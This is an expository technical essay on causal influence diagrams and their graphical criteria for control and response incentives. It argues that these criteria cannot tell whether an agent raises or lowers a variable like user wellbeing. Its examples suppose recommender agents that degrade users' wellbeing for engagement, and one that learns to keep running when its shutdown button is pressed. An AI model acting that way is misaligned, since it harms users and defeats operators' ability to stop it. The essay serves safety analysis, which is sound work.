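# What graphical incentive criteria leave out: the direction and strength of an agent's influence

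## Causal influence diagrams and a running example

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. It has nodes for the agent's choice, the payoff the agent maximises and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an AI system could have reason to influence or respond to when they know which variables affect which, but not the exact numerical relationships.

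Two systems pick posts for a social media feed, and both maximise engagement, such as clicks or time on the site. The tone of the posts affects how users feel, which in turn affects how much they engage. One system settles on posts that leave its users better off, and the other settles on posts that leave them worse off. Both systems have the same causal influence diagram, which raises the question of how much the diagram can show about whether a system helps its users or works against them.

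Influence diagrams were developed in decision analysis in the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, combined influence diagrams with the causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and used them to predict what a decision-maker would do rather than advise one. Papers in 2020 and 2021 sharpened the definitions. More recently, Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extended the framework with constraints on what an agent may choose and variables whose probabilities the modeller leaves open.

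### The diagram

A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows that never lead from a node back to itself. Each node is a variable. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, and utility nodes represent what it maximises. All other nodes are ordinary variables, called "structure nodes" or "chance nodes" in the papers. If an arrow runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second.

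Arrows into a decision are called information links, and they show what the agent can observe before it chooses. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Arrows run from those three measurements to the system's decision, but there is no arrow from sunshine, because the report does not measure it. There is also no arrow from sunshine to the system's utility, because the developers who score the answers cannot observe sunshine either.

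In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) says that the substantive assumptions in a causal diagram are negative and lie in the missing arrows. In his opening example, farmers fumigate soil to control eelworms and so increase their oat crop. By leaving out an arrow from the eelworms present before treatment to the yield, the investigator asserts that those eelworms cannot affect the oats directly, which could be false. The arrow that Pearl does draw from fumigant to yield commits him to much less, because it stands for direct effects "both beneficial and adverse" and he leaves the functional form of every equation unspecified.

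One variable can directly influence another only if an arrow runs from the first to the second. Working out whether that influence is good or bad for the oats requires separate mathematics.

### The model and the policy

A diagram becomes a model once somebody fills in how each variable depends on its parents. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a structural causal influence model as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$, with these parts:

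- $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, with a finite set of possible values for each variable. The values of utility nodes must be real numbers.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of exogenous variables, one for each node, which stand for all the factors that the modeller leaves out.
- $F$ is a set of functions, one for each node except the decision. Each function takes the values of the node's parents and of its exogenous variable, and returns the value of the node.
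- $P$ is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, under which they are independent of one another.

The exogenous variables $\mathcal{E}$ are the model's only source of randomness. Fixing them at values $\varepsilon$ determines every other variable except the decision and its descendants.

The model doesn't specify a function for the decision because the agent supplies one. This function, called a policy and written $\pi$, maps what the agent observes, together with a private source of randomness, to a decision. Once the policy is specified, the model is complete and determines a probability for every event and an expected value for the agent's utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$. (If there are several utility nodes, $U$ is their sum.) A policy is optimal if it maximizes this expected value.

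A policy is optimal relative to a model, not a diagram, because changing one function in $F$ can make the best policy the worst without changing any arrows.

### The running example

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a recommender. It chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect the number of clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, and they do not want polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict. The running example keeps those three arrows and puts wellbeing in the place of opinion:

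- $D$, the decision, is the tone of the posts: $-1$ for inflammatory, $0$ for the default mix, $+1$ for constructive.
- $H$ is the change in the user's wellbeing, with $H = D$.
- $U$, the agent's utility, is engagement, with $U = aD + bH$.

The arrows are $D \to H$, $H \to U$ and $D \to U$. The principal, the person or group the agent should serve, wants $H$ to be high. $a$ measures how much the tone of a post directly drives engagement, and $b$ measures how much engagement depends on wellbeing. Either number can be negative, since people may click more on what angers them, and contented users may spend more of their time elsewhere.

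This example deliberately simplifies a recommender. Nothing in it is random, the agent observes nothing before it chooses, and wellbeing is set equal to tone. It is about the smallest problem in which a decision affects the agent's utility both directly and through something the principal cares about.

The agent observes nothing, so a policy is a choice of one of the three tones or a lottery over them. Since $H = D$, utility simplifies to $U = (a+b)D$, and the optimal policy is $D = +1$ when $a + b$ is positive and $D = -1$ when it is negative.

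### One diagram, many models

A model is compatible with a diagram if its functions take their inputs only from the parents the diagram allows. This is a weak requirement. According to *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the structural model contains explicit quantitative information about all the mechanisms, while the diagram contains only qualitative information about which variables the functions may have used as inputs.

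It is worth counting how much room this leaves, even in the cartoon. Keep the arrow $D \to H$ and drop the equation $H = D$. Both variables take three values, so with no chance involved there are $3^3 = 27$ functions that $H$ might follow:

| How $H$ changes as the tone moves from $-1$ to $0$ to $+1$ | Number of functions |
|---|---|
| Rises at least once and never falls | 7 |
| Falls at least once and never rises | 7 |
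| Stays constant | 3 |
| Rises on one step and falls on the other | 10 |

All 27 are compatible with the diagram, including the constant ones, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it. If we also allow chance, the number of compatible models becomes infinite. If $a$ and $b$ can vary too, the other two arrows likewise permit many different relationships.

This also happens outside toy examples. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* recounts a well-known puzzle about contraceptive pills. The pill lowers a woman's risk of thrombosis by making pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor, less likely, but it also raises the risk through its effect on her blood chemistry. A diagram with arrows from pill to pregnancy, from pregnancy to thrombosis and from pill to thrombosis has the same shape as the recommender's diagram, and its two routes have opposite effects on the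 risk. Older probabilistic theories of causation had trouble with such cases because they took causes to raise the probability of their effects. Graphical theories avoid the trouble because their arrows don't show whether a cause raises or lowers that probability. Weinberger points out that an investigator can still infer this from the probability distribution together with the causal assumptions.

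That is a good trade for most of what statisticians do with causal graphs. They use the graph to find out which quantities they can estimate, and then estimate them, including their signs. Somebody who uses the graph to predict how an AI system will behave may never reach the estimation step, because the system may not exist yet or nobody may have measured how engagement depends on wellbeing.

Everitt and colleagues, who built the framework, count its reliance on structure as both a strength and a weakness. Their conclusions hold even when nobody knows the quantitative relationships, and the arrows often follow from the developers' design choices. But they concede that the same results do not help with "subtler comparisons, such as the relative strength of different incentives". *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which applies the diagrams to media recommenders,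 treats the graphical test similarly. The test can rule out an instrumental goal categorically, but it can otherwise establish only that such a goal is possible.

### Interventions and potential responses

To determine what an agent gains by influencing something, we need to describe what would have happened otherwise. An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. $X$ then no longer depends on its parents, but it still affects other variables as before. In the recommender, $do(H = 1)$ sets wellbeing to $1$ whatever the tone of the posts, so $U = aD + b$.

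A variable's potential response, written with a subscript, is the value the variable takes under an intervention. $H_d$ is the wellbeing that would result if the tone were $d$, and $U_h$ is the engagement that would result if wellbeing were $h$.

Potential responses can also be nested. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects students' test results both directly and through attendance. One nested potential response is the test results students would get if the lecture stayed offline but their attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. It includes only the effect that going online has on test results through attendance.

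For the recommender the nested response is $U_{H_d}$, and the definition is

$$U_{H_d}(\varepsilon) = U_h(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } h = H_d(\varepsilon).$$

Suppose the policy is to show constructive posts, so $D = +1$, $H = 1$ and $U = a + b$. Now take $d = -1$, the inflammatory tone, and let it act through wellbeing alone.

First work out what wellbeing would be under inflammatory posts: $H_{-1} = -1$. Then go back to the original situation, in which the posts are constructive, and change wellbeing to that value. The direct term still has $D = +1$ in it, so

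$$U_{H_{-1}} = a \cdot (+1) + b \cdot (-1) = a - b.$$

By contrast, an ordinary intervention on the decision changes both terms and gives $U_{-1} = -a - b$. Moving from constructive to inflammatory posts lowers the agent's utility by $2a + 2b$ (or raises it, if this sum is negative), and $2b$ of that change comes through wellbeing. The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive is based on comparing $U_{H_d}$ with $U$.

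$U_{H_{-1}}$ describes a situation that no real feed could produce, in which users read constructive posts but feel as though they had read inflammatory ones. The calculation still works because the model contains functions, which give a definite answer even for combinations of inputs that never occur, and because the exogenous variables keep the same values $\varepsilon$ in both steps. The 2019 paper used conditional probabilities, but its successors switched to functions, which are much better suited to nested hypotheticals.

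### What "raises" and "lowers" presuppose

The question of whether the agent's policy raises or lowers $H$ makes sense only with two additions that the definitions so far do not require.

To say that a decision raises $H$, we need an order on the values of $H$. By definition, utility nodes in a model take real values, but an ordinary variable needs only a finite list of possible values. If $H$ were the topic of the post that a user remembers best (sport, politics, cooking), the diagram and all the potential responses would still make sense, but "raises $H$" would mean nothing. In the running example the order is $-1 < 0 < 1$, and higher values are better for the principal.

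Ranking outcomes is not quite enough to compare lotteries, because their averages also depend on the distances between levels. A recommender that tosses a coin between inflammatory and constructive posts leaves average wellbeing at $0$. Relabeling the best outcome as $5$ preserves the order, but the same coin toss then raises the average to $2$.

The other addition is a baseline, the reference action or world against which $H$ counts as raised or lowered. The philosopher Hitchcock gives the example of a golfer who slices her shot. The slice makes a hole-in-one less likely than hitting the ball squarely would, but more likely than not swinging at all. There is no further fact about whether slicing as such raises or lowers the chance. Likewise, the default posts leave wellbeing one unit higher than inflammatory posts would and one unit lower than constructive posts would.

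In the running example, the baseline is $D = 0$, the default mix. Which baseline is right for judging harm to a principal is a separate question. A policy $\pi$ therefore raises wellbeing if $\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] > \mathbb{E}[H_0]$ and lowers it if $\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] < \mathbb{E}[H_0]$. Since $H_0 = 0$, constructive posts raise wellbeing by one unit and inflammatory posts lower it by one.

Even with a baseline, the arrow as a whole may not have a single direction. Weinberger notes that when a cause has more than two values, its role may be indeterminate, because some increases raise the effect and others lower it. Ten of the 27 functions behave this way. Under $H = D^2$, for example, constructive and inflammatory posts both raise wellbeing above the default. Since $D$ has no single direction of influence on $H$ here, it makes more sense to ask which way a particular policy moves $H$.

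## Control incentives and why the graph cannot give a direction

A recommender might use its choice of posts to change how users feel. To analyze this kind of incentive, Everitt and colleagues ask whether the agent would gain from controlling a variable, such as users' feelings, and whether it is able to. Decision analysts have had a measure of the gain, called value of control, since the 1980s. The instrumental control incentive also takes into account the agent's ability to control the variable. Both can be tested using only the graph's arrows, but neither test shows whether the agent will push the variable up or down.

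### Value of control

Suppose a player earns one unit of utility for correctly guessing how a hidden fair coin landed. Her expected utility is 0.5. If she could place the coin herself, she would put it heads up, say "heads" and be certain to earn 1. Control of the coin is therefore worth 0.5 to her. The example comes from Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), which extends the 2021 paper.

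In general, a variable $X$ other than the decision has positive value of control in a model if

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\, g^X}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}].$$

Here the agent picks $g^X$, a new function for $X$, together with its policy. The new function replaces the old one but may use only the same inputs. The left side is the best the agent can do in the original model, and the right side is the best it could do if it could also replace $X$'s function. The right side is never smaller, because the agent could always keep the old function.

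In the recommender, the left side is $|a+b|$. With control of wellbeing, the agent could choose tone and wellbeing separately and collect $|a|$ from the one and $|b|$ from the other. Control of $H$ is therefore worth

$$|a| + |b| - |a+b|,$$

which is zero unless $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, and then it is twice the smaller of $|a|$ and $|b|$. When both numbers have the same sign, the best tone already puts wellbeing where the agent would have put it anyway.

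This measures utility, not wellbeing. Control of $H$ is worth 2 both when $a=2$ and $b=-1$ and when $a=-2$ and $b=1$, but an agent with that control would set $H$ to $-1$ in the first case and $+1$ in the second.

A diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ exactly when a directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node after the analyst deletes any information links that cannot help the agent choose. The recommender observes nothing, so there are no links to delete, and the arrow $H \to U$ is enough for the diagram to admit positive value of control for $H$.

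Value of control does not account for what the agent can do. As Carey and colleagues point out, a chess program would gain from its opponent's immediate resignation whether or not it could bring that about. In the 2021 paper's recommender diagram, the node for users' original opinions, which they hold before seeing any posts, also meets the criterion, although no choice of posts can change those opinions.

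### The instrumental control incentive

To bring in the agent's abilities, Everitt and colleagues use the nested potential response $U_{X_d}$, in which decision $d$ acts on utility through $X$ alone. A model has an instrumental control incentive on $X$, in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (one particular set of values for whatever the agent observes), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

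They put the idea as a question: if the agent could choose $D$ to influence $X$ independently of everything else that $D$ influences, would that choice matter?

The 2021 definition doesn't say whether the inequality has to hold for every alternative $d$ or only for some. Carey and colleagues had specified a year earlier that, for each optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some alternative decision in some context with positive probability. "Some" is the only workable reading, because the two sides are equal when $d$ is what the policy does anyway.

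In the recommender there is only one context, because the agent observes nothing. Write $D^*$ for the optimal tone. Then $U = aD^* + bD^*$ and $U_{H_d} = aD^* + bd$, so

$$U - U_{H_d} = b\,(D^* - d).$$

There is always some $d$ other than $D^*$, so the incentive is present whenever $b \neq 0$, regardless of the value of $a$. (If $a+b=0$, every policy is optimal, and the same result holds with the average tone in place of $D^*$.) Statisticians would call this difference a natural indirect effect. The definition requires only that it is not zero.

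Everitt and colleagues describe the new incentive as a refinement of value of control to nodes that the agent can influence. This is true of diagrams, in that any diagram that admits a control incentive on a variable also admits positive value of control for it, but an individual model can have a control incentive without positive value of control. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the recommender has a control incentive on wellbeing because its whole payoff comes through wellbeing, but it would gain nothing from controlling wellbeing because it already gets the level it would choose.

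### The path test

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The recommender's diagram has the path $D \to H \to U$, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on wellbeing ($H$).

Everitt and colleagues prove that this test is sound and complete. In Carey's thesis, a graphical test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, no decision problem with that graph has the incentive. It is complete if, whenever it does not rule out an incentive for a graph, at least one decision problem with that graph has the incentive.

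The criterion is sound because, if the path is missing, either no path leads from $D$ to $X$ or no path leads from $X$ to any utility node. In the first case, the decision cannot change $X$, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing $X$ cannot change utility. In both cases, $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ for every setting of the exogenous variables, so their expectations are equal. This proof does not require the policy to be optimal, so it also applies to badly trained agents.

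The completeness proof requires only one model with the incentive, and it uses about the simplest there is. The decision is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is fixed at 0. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have under the decision 0, that 0 would be copied down the path and utility would be 0. The two utilities differ, so the incentive is present.

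In that model the agent raises $X$. If we change one function, so that the utility node returns 1 minus what it receives, the best decision becomes 0. The agent then keeps $X$ at 0 and still gets a utility of 1. Utility would fall to 0 if $X$ took its value under the decision 1, so this model also has the incentive and would have worked equally well in the proof.

A path can also be active without producing any incentive. Let engagement be $U = aD + HN$, where $N$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on a fair coin toss. Wellbeing then affects how much engagement varies but not its average, so an agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing by influencing wellbeing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) had already addressed this problem for a test of what an agent gains by observing a variable. Standard results on causal graphs guarantee that connected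 variables are dependent in some model, but the completeness proof required a difference in expected utility, so the paper constructs a model that has one.

### Six recommenders with one diagram

The table shows six versions of the running example. Its fifth column, $U_{H_0}$, is the engagement the agent would get if it kept its optimal tone but wellbeing were what the default posts would have produced.

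| $(a, b)$ | Optimal $D$ | $H$ | $U$ | $U$ with $H$ as under $D=0$ | Control incentive on $H$? | Value of control of $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $0$ | Yes | $0$ |
| $(0, -1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $0$ | Yes | $0$ |
| $(0, 0.001)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $0.001$ | $0$ | Yes | $0$ |
| $(2, -1)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $2$ | Yes | $2$ |
| $(-2, 1)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ | $2$ | Yes | $2$ |
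| $(1, 0)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $1$ | $1$ | No | $0$ |

With $(0,1)$, contented users engage more and the system makes them more contented. With $(0,-1)$, unhappy users engage more and the system makes them unhappy. Both systems get a utility of 1 and would lose all of it if they had no effect on wellbeing, so a measure based only on the agent's utility cannot distinguish them. The $(0, 0.001)$ recommender also counts as having the incentive, although it would lose only a thousandth as much utility.

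With the $(2,-1)$ recommender, constructive posts directly add 2 units of engagement, but they also make people feel better, and people who feel better spend less time on the site, which reduces engagement by 1. The system shows the constructive posts anyway, though it would get more engagement if it could show them without improving wellbeing. It has a control incentive on wellbeing, and it raises wellbeing, but not because of that incentive. Its users are also vulnerable, because if the system ever acquired a separate way to influence their mood, it would drive wellbeing down to $-1$ and get 3 units of engagement.

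By contrast, the $(-2,1)$ recommender harms its users even though it would gain from their being happy, because inflammatory posts directly add more engagement than the users' unhappiness removes. The same can happen outside social media. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose that students learn more when they attend, that an online lecture keeps some of them at home, and that replaying it helps them more than the lost attendance hurts. The lecturer then puts the lecture online. There is a control incentive on attendance, and attendance helps the lecturer's goal, but the lecturer's decision lowers it.

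So a control incentive doesn't mean that the agent moves the variable in the direction that would help the agent. Wellbeing can rise or fall whether more of it would raise or reduce the agent's utility.

An agent can also change a variable that it has no incentive to control. The $(1,0)$ recommender raises wellbeing by a full unit as a side effect, and a $(-1,0)$ recommender would lower it by a full unit. These effects would be the same if we deleted the arrow $H \to U$. A missing path proves only that the agent cannot gain or lose utility through $H$.

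### When the path is missing only on paper

The settings $(0,1)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(1,0)$ also all give $U = D$ for every tone, so under any given policy they would produce identical records of tone, wellbeing and engagement. They differ only in what would happen if somebody changed wellbeing without changing the tone.

This matters to anyone who relies on a missing path to rule out an incentive. An analyst who has only the records could leave out the arrow $H \to U$, attribute all the engagement to $D \to U$, and fit the data perfectly. The path test would then show no control incentive on wellbeing, which would be wrong for the $(0,1)$ recommender. Everitt and colleagues give the same warning in an appendix. They compare two diagrams that imply the same joint distribution under every policy, one of which omits a real causal link, and note that only the fully causal diagram gives the correct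 incentives. Both diagrams would have met older definitions of a causal influence diagram.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as the agent. Carey discusses a Q-learner, a reinforcement learning system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the next state of its environment lies on a path from its decision to its utility, so the diagram admits a control incentive on that state. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, its utility is the estimate itself, which depends on the current state and the action. No path from decision to utility then runs through the next state, and the control incentive disappears. The system is the same under both models, and Carey warns that any harmful influence it has on the next state may still be finely tuned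 to its objective.

### Where the direction drops out

The definition uses $\neq$ rather than $>$. Carey and colleagues gloss it roughly as meaning that either the agent stands to gain by controlling $X$, or it would be worse off if it no longer could. The "or" joins two different situations, since the $(0,1)$ recommender would lose utility if its influence on wellbeing were removed, whereas the $(2,-1)$ recommender would gain. Carey's thesis at one point describes the incentive as showing that the change to $X$ reduces performance, which is stronger than the definition in the same chapter. For $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, the change raises utility from 1 to 2.

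What if we simply tighten the definition, and require that utility is higher with the agent's actual effect on $X$ than with some alternative?

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

The stricter definition excludes $(2,-1)$ and $(-2,1)$, where every alternative level of wellbeing would give the agent more. But the graphical test doesn't change. Without a path, the two sides are still equal, and in the copying model from the completeness proof the comparison is 1 against 0, which also satisfies the stricter definition. We therefore can't tell from the graph whether a model meets the stricter definition or only the original one.

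Graphical criteria help in one kind of diagram, where every directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through $H$. Giving $H$ the value it would have under $d$ then has the same effect on utility as choosing $d$, and an optimal policy does at least as well as $d$. The agent's effect on $H$ therefore never lowers its utility, so any incentive satisfies the stricter definition. Deleting the arrow $D \to U$ from the recommender forces $a$ to be zero, which rules out the two awkward settings but leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have opposite effects on users.

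The stricter definition cannot separate those two because it compares only utilities. It resets $H$ but does not use whether one value of $H$ is higher than another, so it would work just as well if the values of $H$ had no order, as when $H$ is the topic of a post.

The word "admits" also loses information, because a graph admits an incentive if even one model compatible with it has that incentive. When Everitt and colleagues apply the test to their own recommender, they conclude that the agent "may seek to influence" users' opinions, and they suggest that it might stir up strong emotions because emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. That is a plausible guess about people, but it doesn't come from the diagram, which would be the same if calm users were easier to predict.

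Perhaps the incentive is nearly always present when the graph admits it. Carey says that this has yet to be established, but suggests that it might be proved in the way Meek proved that connected variables in a causal graph are almost always dependent. For the recommender this is easy to check, because the incentive is absent only on the line $b=0$ in the plane of all pairs $(a,b)$. But knowing that the incentive is present doesn't tell us the direction of the agent's influence. The agent raises wellbeing on one side of the line $a+b=0$ and lowers it on the other. If we picked the angle of $(a,b)$ from the origin at random (an arbitrary choice, but a neutral one), wellbeing would go up half the time. In a quarter of cases, the agent would move wellbeing against its own interest in it.

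### A proof by relabelling

Suppose that, besides the graph, we know the expected utility of every policy, which policies are optimal, and what the agent would gain or lose if $H$ took the value it would have under any other decision. We still can't work out which way the agent moves $H$.

Take any model in which $H$ is an ordinary variable downstream of the decision and its values have an order. Let $r$ be the function that reverses this order, swapping the highest value with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Applying $r$ twice brings back the original value. Build a second model by making two changes:

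- Where the old function for $H$ returned $h$, the new one returns $r(h)$.
- Each child of $H$ first applies $r$ to the value it receives from $H$, and then uses its old function.

The second model has the same diagram, since $H$ has the same parents and children as before. It also has the same policies. The agent cannot observe $H$ before choosing $D$, because an arrow from $H$ to $D$ would create a cycle.

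For any fixed policy and setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, everything upstream of $H$ has the same value in both models. Where $H$ had the value $h$ in the original model, it has $r(h)$ in the new one. Its children undo this reversal, so they and everything downstream of them, including utility, have the same values as before. Every policy therefore gives the agent the same utility in both models, so the optimal policies are the same.

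This also holds for the nested potential responses. Under any decision $d$, the new model has $r(H_d)$ where the old one had $H_d$, the children reverse it back, and the agent's utility is unchanged. Whether there is a control incentive on $H$, and how much utility is at stake, are therefore the same in both models. The value of control is also the same, because any function the agent might substitute for $H$ in one model has a reversed counterpart in the other.

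But wherever the policy put $H$ above its baseline value in the first model, it puts $H$ below that value in the second.

For the recommender, $r(h) = -h$ turns the model with $H = D$ and $U = aD + bH$ into a second model with $H = -D$ and $U = aD - bH$. With $(a,b) = (0,1)$, the agent chooses constructive posts and earns 1 in both models. The agent would earn 0 in both if wellbeing stayed at its value under the default posts. But wellbeing is $+1$ in the first model and $-1$ in the second.

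(The reversal also flips the average change in $H$ when the values are evenly spaced, as they are here. If the spacing is uneven, replace each value $h$ by $-h$ instead. This changes the list of values that $H$ can take but none of the arrows.)

The second model describes a world in which constructive posts make people feel worse, perhaps because they find them preachy, and people who feel worse stay on the site longer. It would be the first model under different names only if we also swapped what the principal wants. But $+1$ still means that users are better off, and the principal still wants them to be. To find out which world we are in, we would have to measure how users feel. More data on the agent's choices and earnings wouldn't help, because they are identical in the two worlds.

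### When the variable is itself a utility node

The proof doesn't work if $H$ is a utility node. The agent is then maximising $H$'s values, and utility nodes have no children that could undo the reversal. After the relabelling, an agent that used to seek high values of $H$ would be seeking what we used to call low ones.

If $H$ is the only utility node, the diagram does give a direction, because an optimal policy by definition achieves an expected value of $H$ at least as high as any fixed action would, including the default. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender, for example, an optimal system won't deliver fewer clicks on average than any fixed selection of posts.

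The guarantee no longer holds when there are several utility nodes, because the agent maximises their sum. Suppose the designers reward the recommender for wellbeing, with $H = D$, and for advertising revenue, with $V = -2D$. The total is $-D$, so the recommender shows inflammatory posts and wellbeing falls to $-1$, even though wellbeing has its own utility node.

### What the authors claim for the method

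Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria don't help determine the relative strength of incentives, that an analyst must already know the causal relationships, and that causal diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. Carey's thesis adds that graphical criteria can give a definitive answer only when they rule an incentive out. Neither discussion addresses whether an agent will raise or lower the variable. This gap is arguably more basic than the one about strength, since two equally strong incentives can have opposite effects on the people the system serves.

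The defence of graphical criteria, that their conclusions hold without the numbers, is strongest when a path is missing, because the soundness proof holds for every function and every probability. If designers reward a recommender for predicted clicks and so cut the path through users' opinions, they don't need to know whether anger or contentment is better for business, because the system has nothing to gain by making users feel either.

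The defence is much weaker when a path is present. The test covers every compatible model, including recommenders that improve their users' lives and recommenders that make them miserable. An auditor who finds the path learns that wellbeing deserves a closer look, which is useful to know before anyone builds the system.

Carey acknowledges that the criteria are not always worth using. With abundant experimental data, he says, we might compute the safety property we care about directly, and then we would not need the incentive concepts or the graphical tests.

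## Response incentives do not tell obeying from defying

Control incentives concern what an agent might influence, but designers also care about what influences the agent. A recommender should stop when somebody presses its stop button, and a program that assesses university applicants should not change its verdict because of an applicant's race. Everitt and colleagues define response incentives to identify which variables an optimal agent's decision depends on. An analyst can check for a response incentive using only the graph's arrows, but the check gives the same result for a system that stops when told to and one that keeps running.

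### Which variables an agent responds to

A policy responds to a variable $X$ if, for some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables, the decision changes:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

A model has a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. The agent's policy stays the same when $X$ changes, so its decision can change only if its observations do. The agent doesn't have to observe $X$ directly, because a change in $X$ can affect something else that it observes.

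In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. Race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade at university. Gender has no effect on grades. The predictor's utility is its accuracy, which depends on the predicted and actual grades.

Both gender and high school have arrows into the decision, but an agent may have no use for something it observes. An observation is nonrequisite if it carries no further information about the utility that the decision can affect, once we know the decision and everything else the agent observes. In symbols, where $\mathbf{U}^D$ stands for the utility nodes downstream of the decision,

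$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

The graphical test for this is called d-separation. We trace every route from the observation to the utility, ignoring which way the arrows point, and check whether each one is blocked. A variable in the middle of a route blocks it if we know the variable's value. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the route meet head to head, which blocks the route unless we know its value or the value of something downstream of it.

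Two paths connect gender to accuracy. The first goes through the predicted grade and is blocked because we know that grade. The second goes from gender to the predicted grade, back to the high school, and then through education and the actual grade to accuracy. Two arrows meet at the predicted grade on this path, so knowing the predicted grade opens the path there, but knowing the high school blocks it. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. The high school is requisite because nothing blocks its path through education and the actual grade.

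A diagram's minimal reduction is the diagram without the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision. A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to the decision. The university's diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, through the high school, but not on gender.

A missing path is weaker evidence here than it was for control incentives, where the conclusion held for every policy, optimal or not. The soundness proof for response incentives shows only that at least one optimal policy uses just the requisite observations, and so does not respond to $X$ when there is no path. Another optimal policy might still respond to gender if doing so does not reduce accuracy, and a badly trained predictor might respond to it even when that does reduce accuracy.

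### A shutdown button

Now give the recommender a stop button, with $B=1$ if somebody presses it and $B=0$ otherwise. For this example the decision is whether to shut down ($D=1$) or keep running ($D=0$), rather than the tone of the posts. The agent observes the button, and its utility depends on both variables, so the arrows are $B \to D$, $B \to U$ and $D \to U$. The probability $q$ of a press is strictly between 0 and 1. Consider two utility functions:

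- The agent gets 1 if $D = B$ and 0 otherwise.
- The agent gets 1 if $D = 1-B$ and 0 otherwise.

The arrow $B \to U$ makes the button a requisite observation, so the diagram admits a response incentive on it. Both models have that incentive, because changing the state of the button changes the decision in each. With the first utility function, the only optimal policy is to shut down when somebody presses the button and run otherwise. With the second, the only optimal policy is to run when somebody presses the button and shut down otherwise.

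The agents' earnings don't distinguish them, because both earn 1. Without seeing the button, each agent could only bet on the button's more likely state and earn $\max(q, 1-q)$ on average, so seeing it is worth $\min(q, 1-q)$ to each.

Something like the second utility function could arise by accident. Suppose a feed costs more to run than it earns except when traffic is heavy, and operators mostly press the button when a harmful post is spreading fast. A press is then a sign of heavy traffic, so a system that maximises profit could learn to run when the button is pressed and shut down when it is not.

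The relabelling argument for wellbeing also works for any decision with two values. Suppose we swap the two values of $D$ in the function for every variable that depends directly on it. The new optimal policies are the old ones with the decision reversed, and they respond to the same variables. But an optimal agent now keeps running wherever it used to shut down.

The response incentive also leaves out how often an agent obeys. Suppose the recommender can see how many users are online, and that every number from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Running earns it one unit per user. Shutting down earns it $c$ if somebody has pressed the button, and nothing otherwise. With $c = 1.5$, it obeys only when a single user is online and ignores 99 presses in 100. The response incentive is still present, because the definition requires only one setting in which the decision changes. With $c = 50.5$ the recommender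 obeys half the presses, and with $c = 100.5$ it obeys them all, but the diagram is the same in every case. The direction of the response can also vary, since an agent could obey the button in the morning and do the opposite in the evening.

Everitt and colleagues suggest that an incentive to respond to a shutdown button may be desirable, "so that when asked to shut down, it does so". A system that runs normally and always obeys its button must respond to it, but a system can also respond without ever obeying. When Carey revised this passage for his thesis, he replaced the general incentive with a specific condition called obedience.

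### Unfair to whom?

Response incentives have a close counterpart in research on fairness. A policy $\pi$ is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$, such as race, if changing the attribute would not change the chance of any decision:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a).$$

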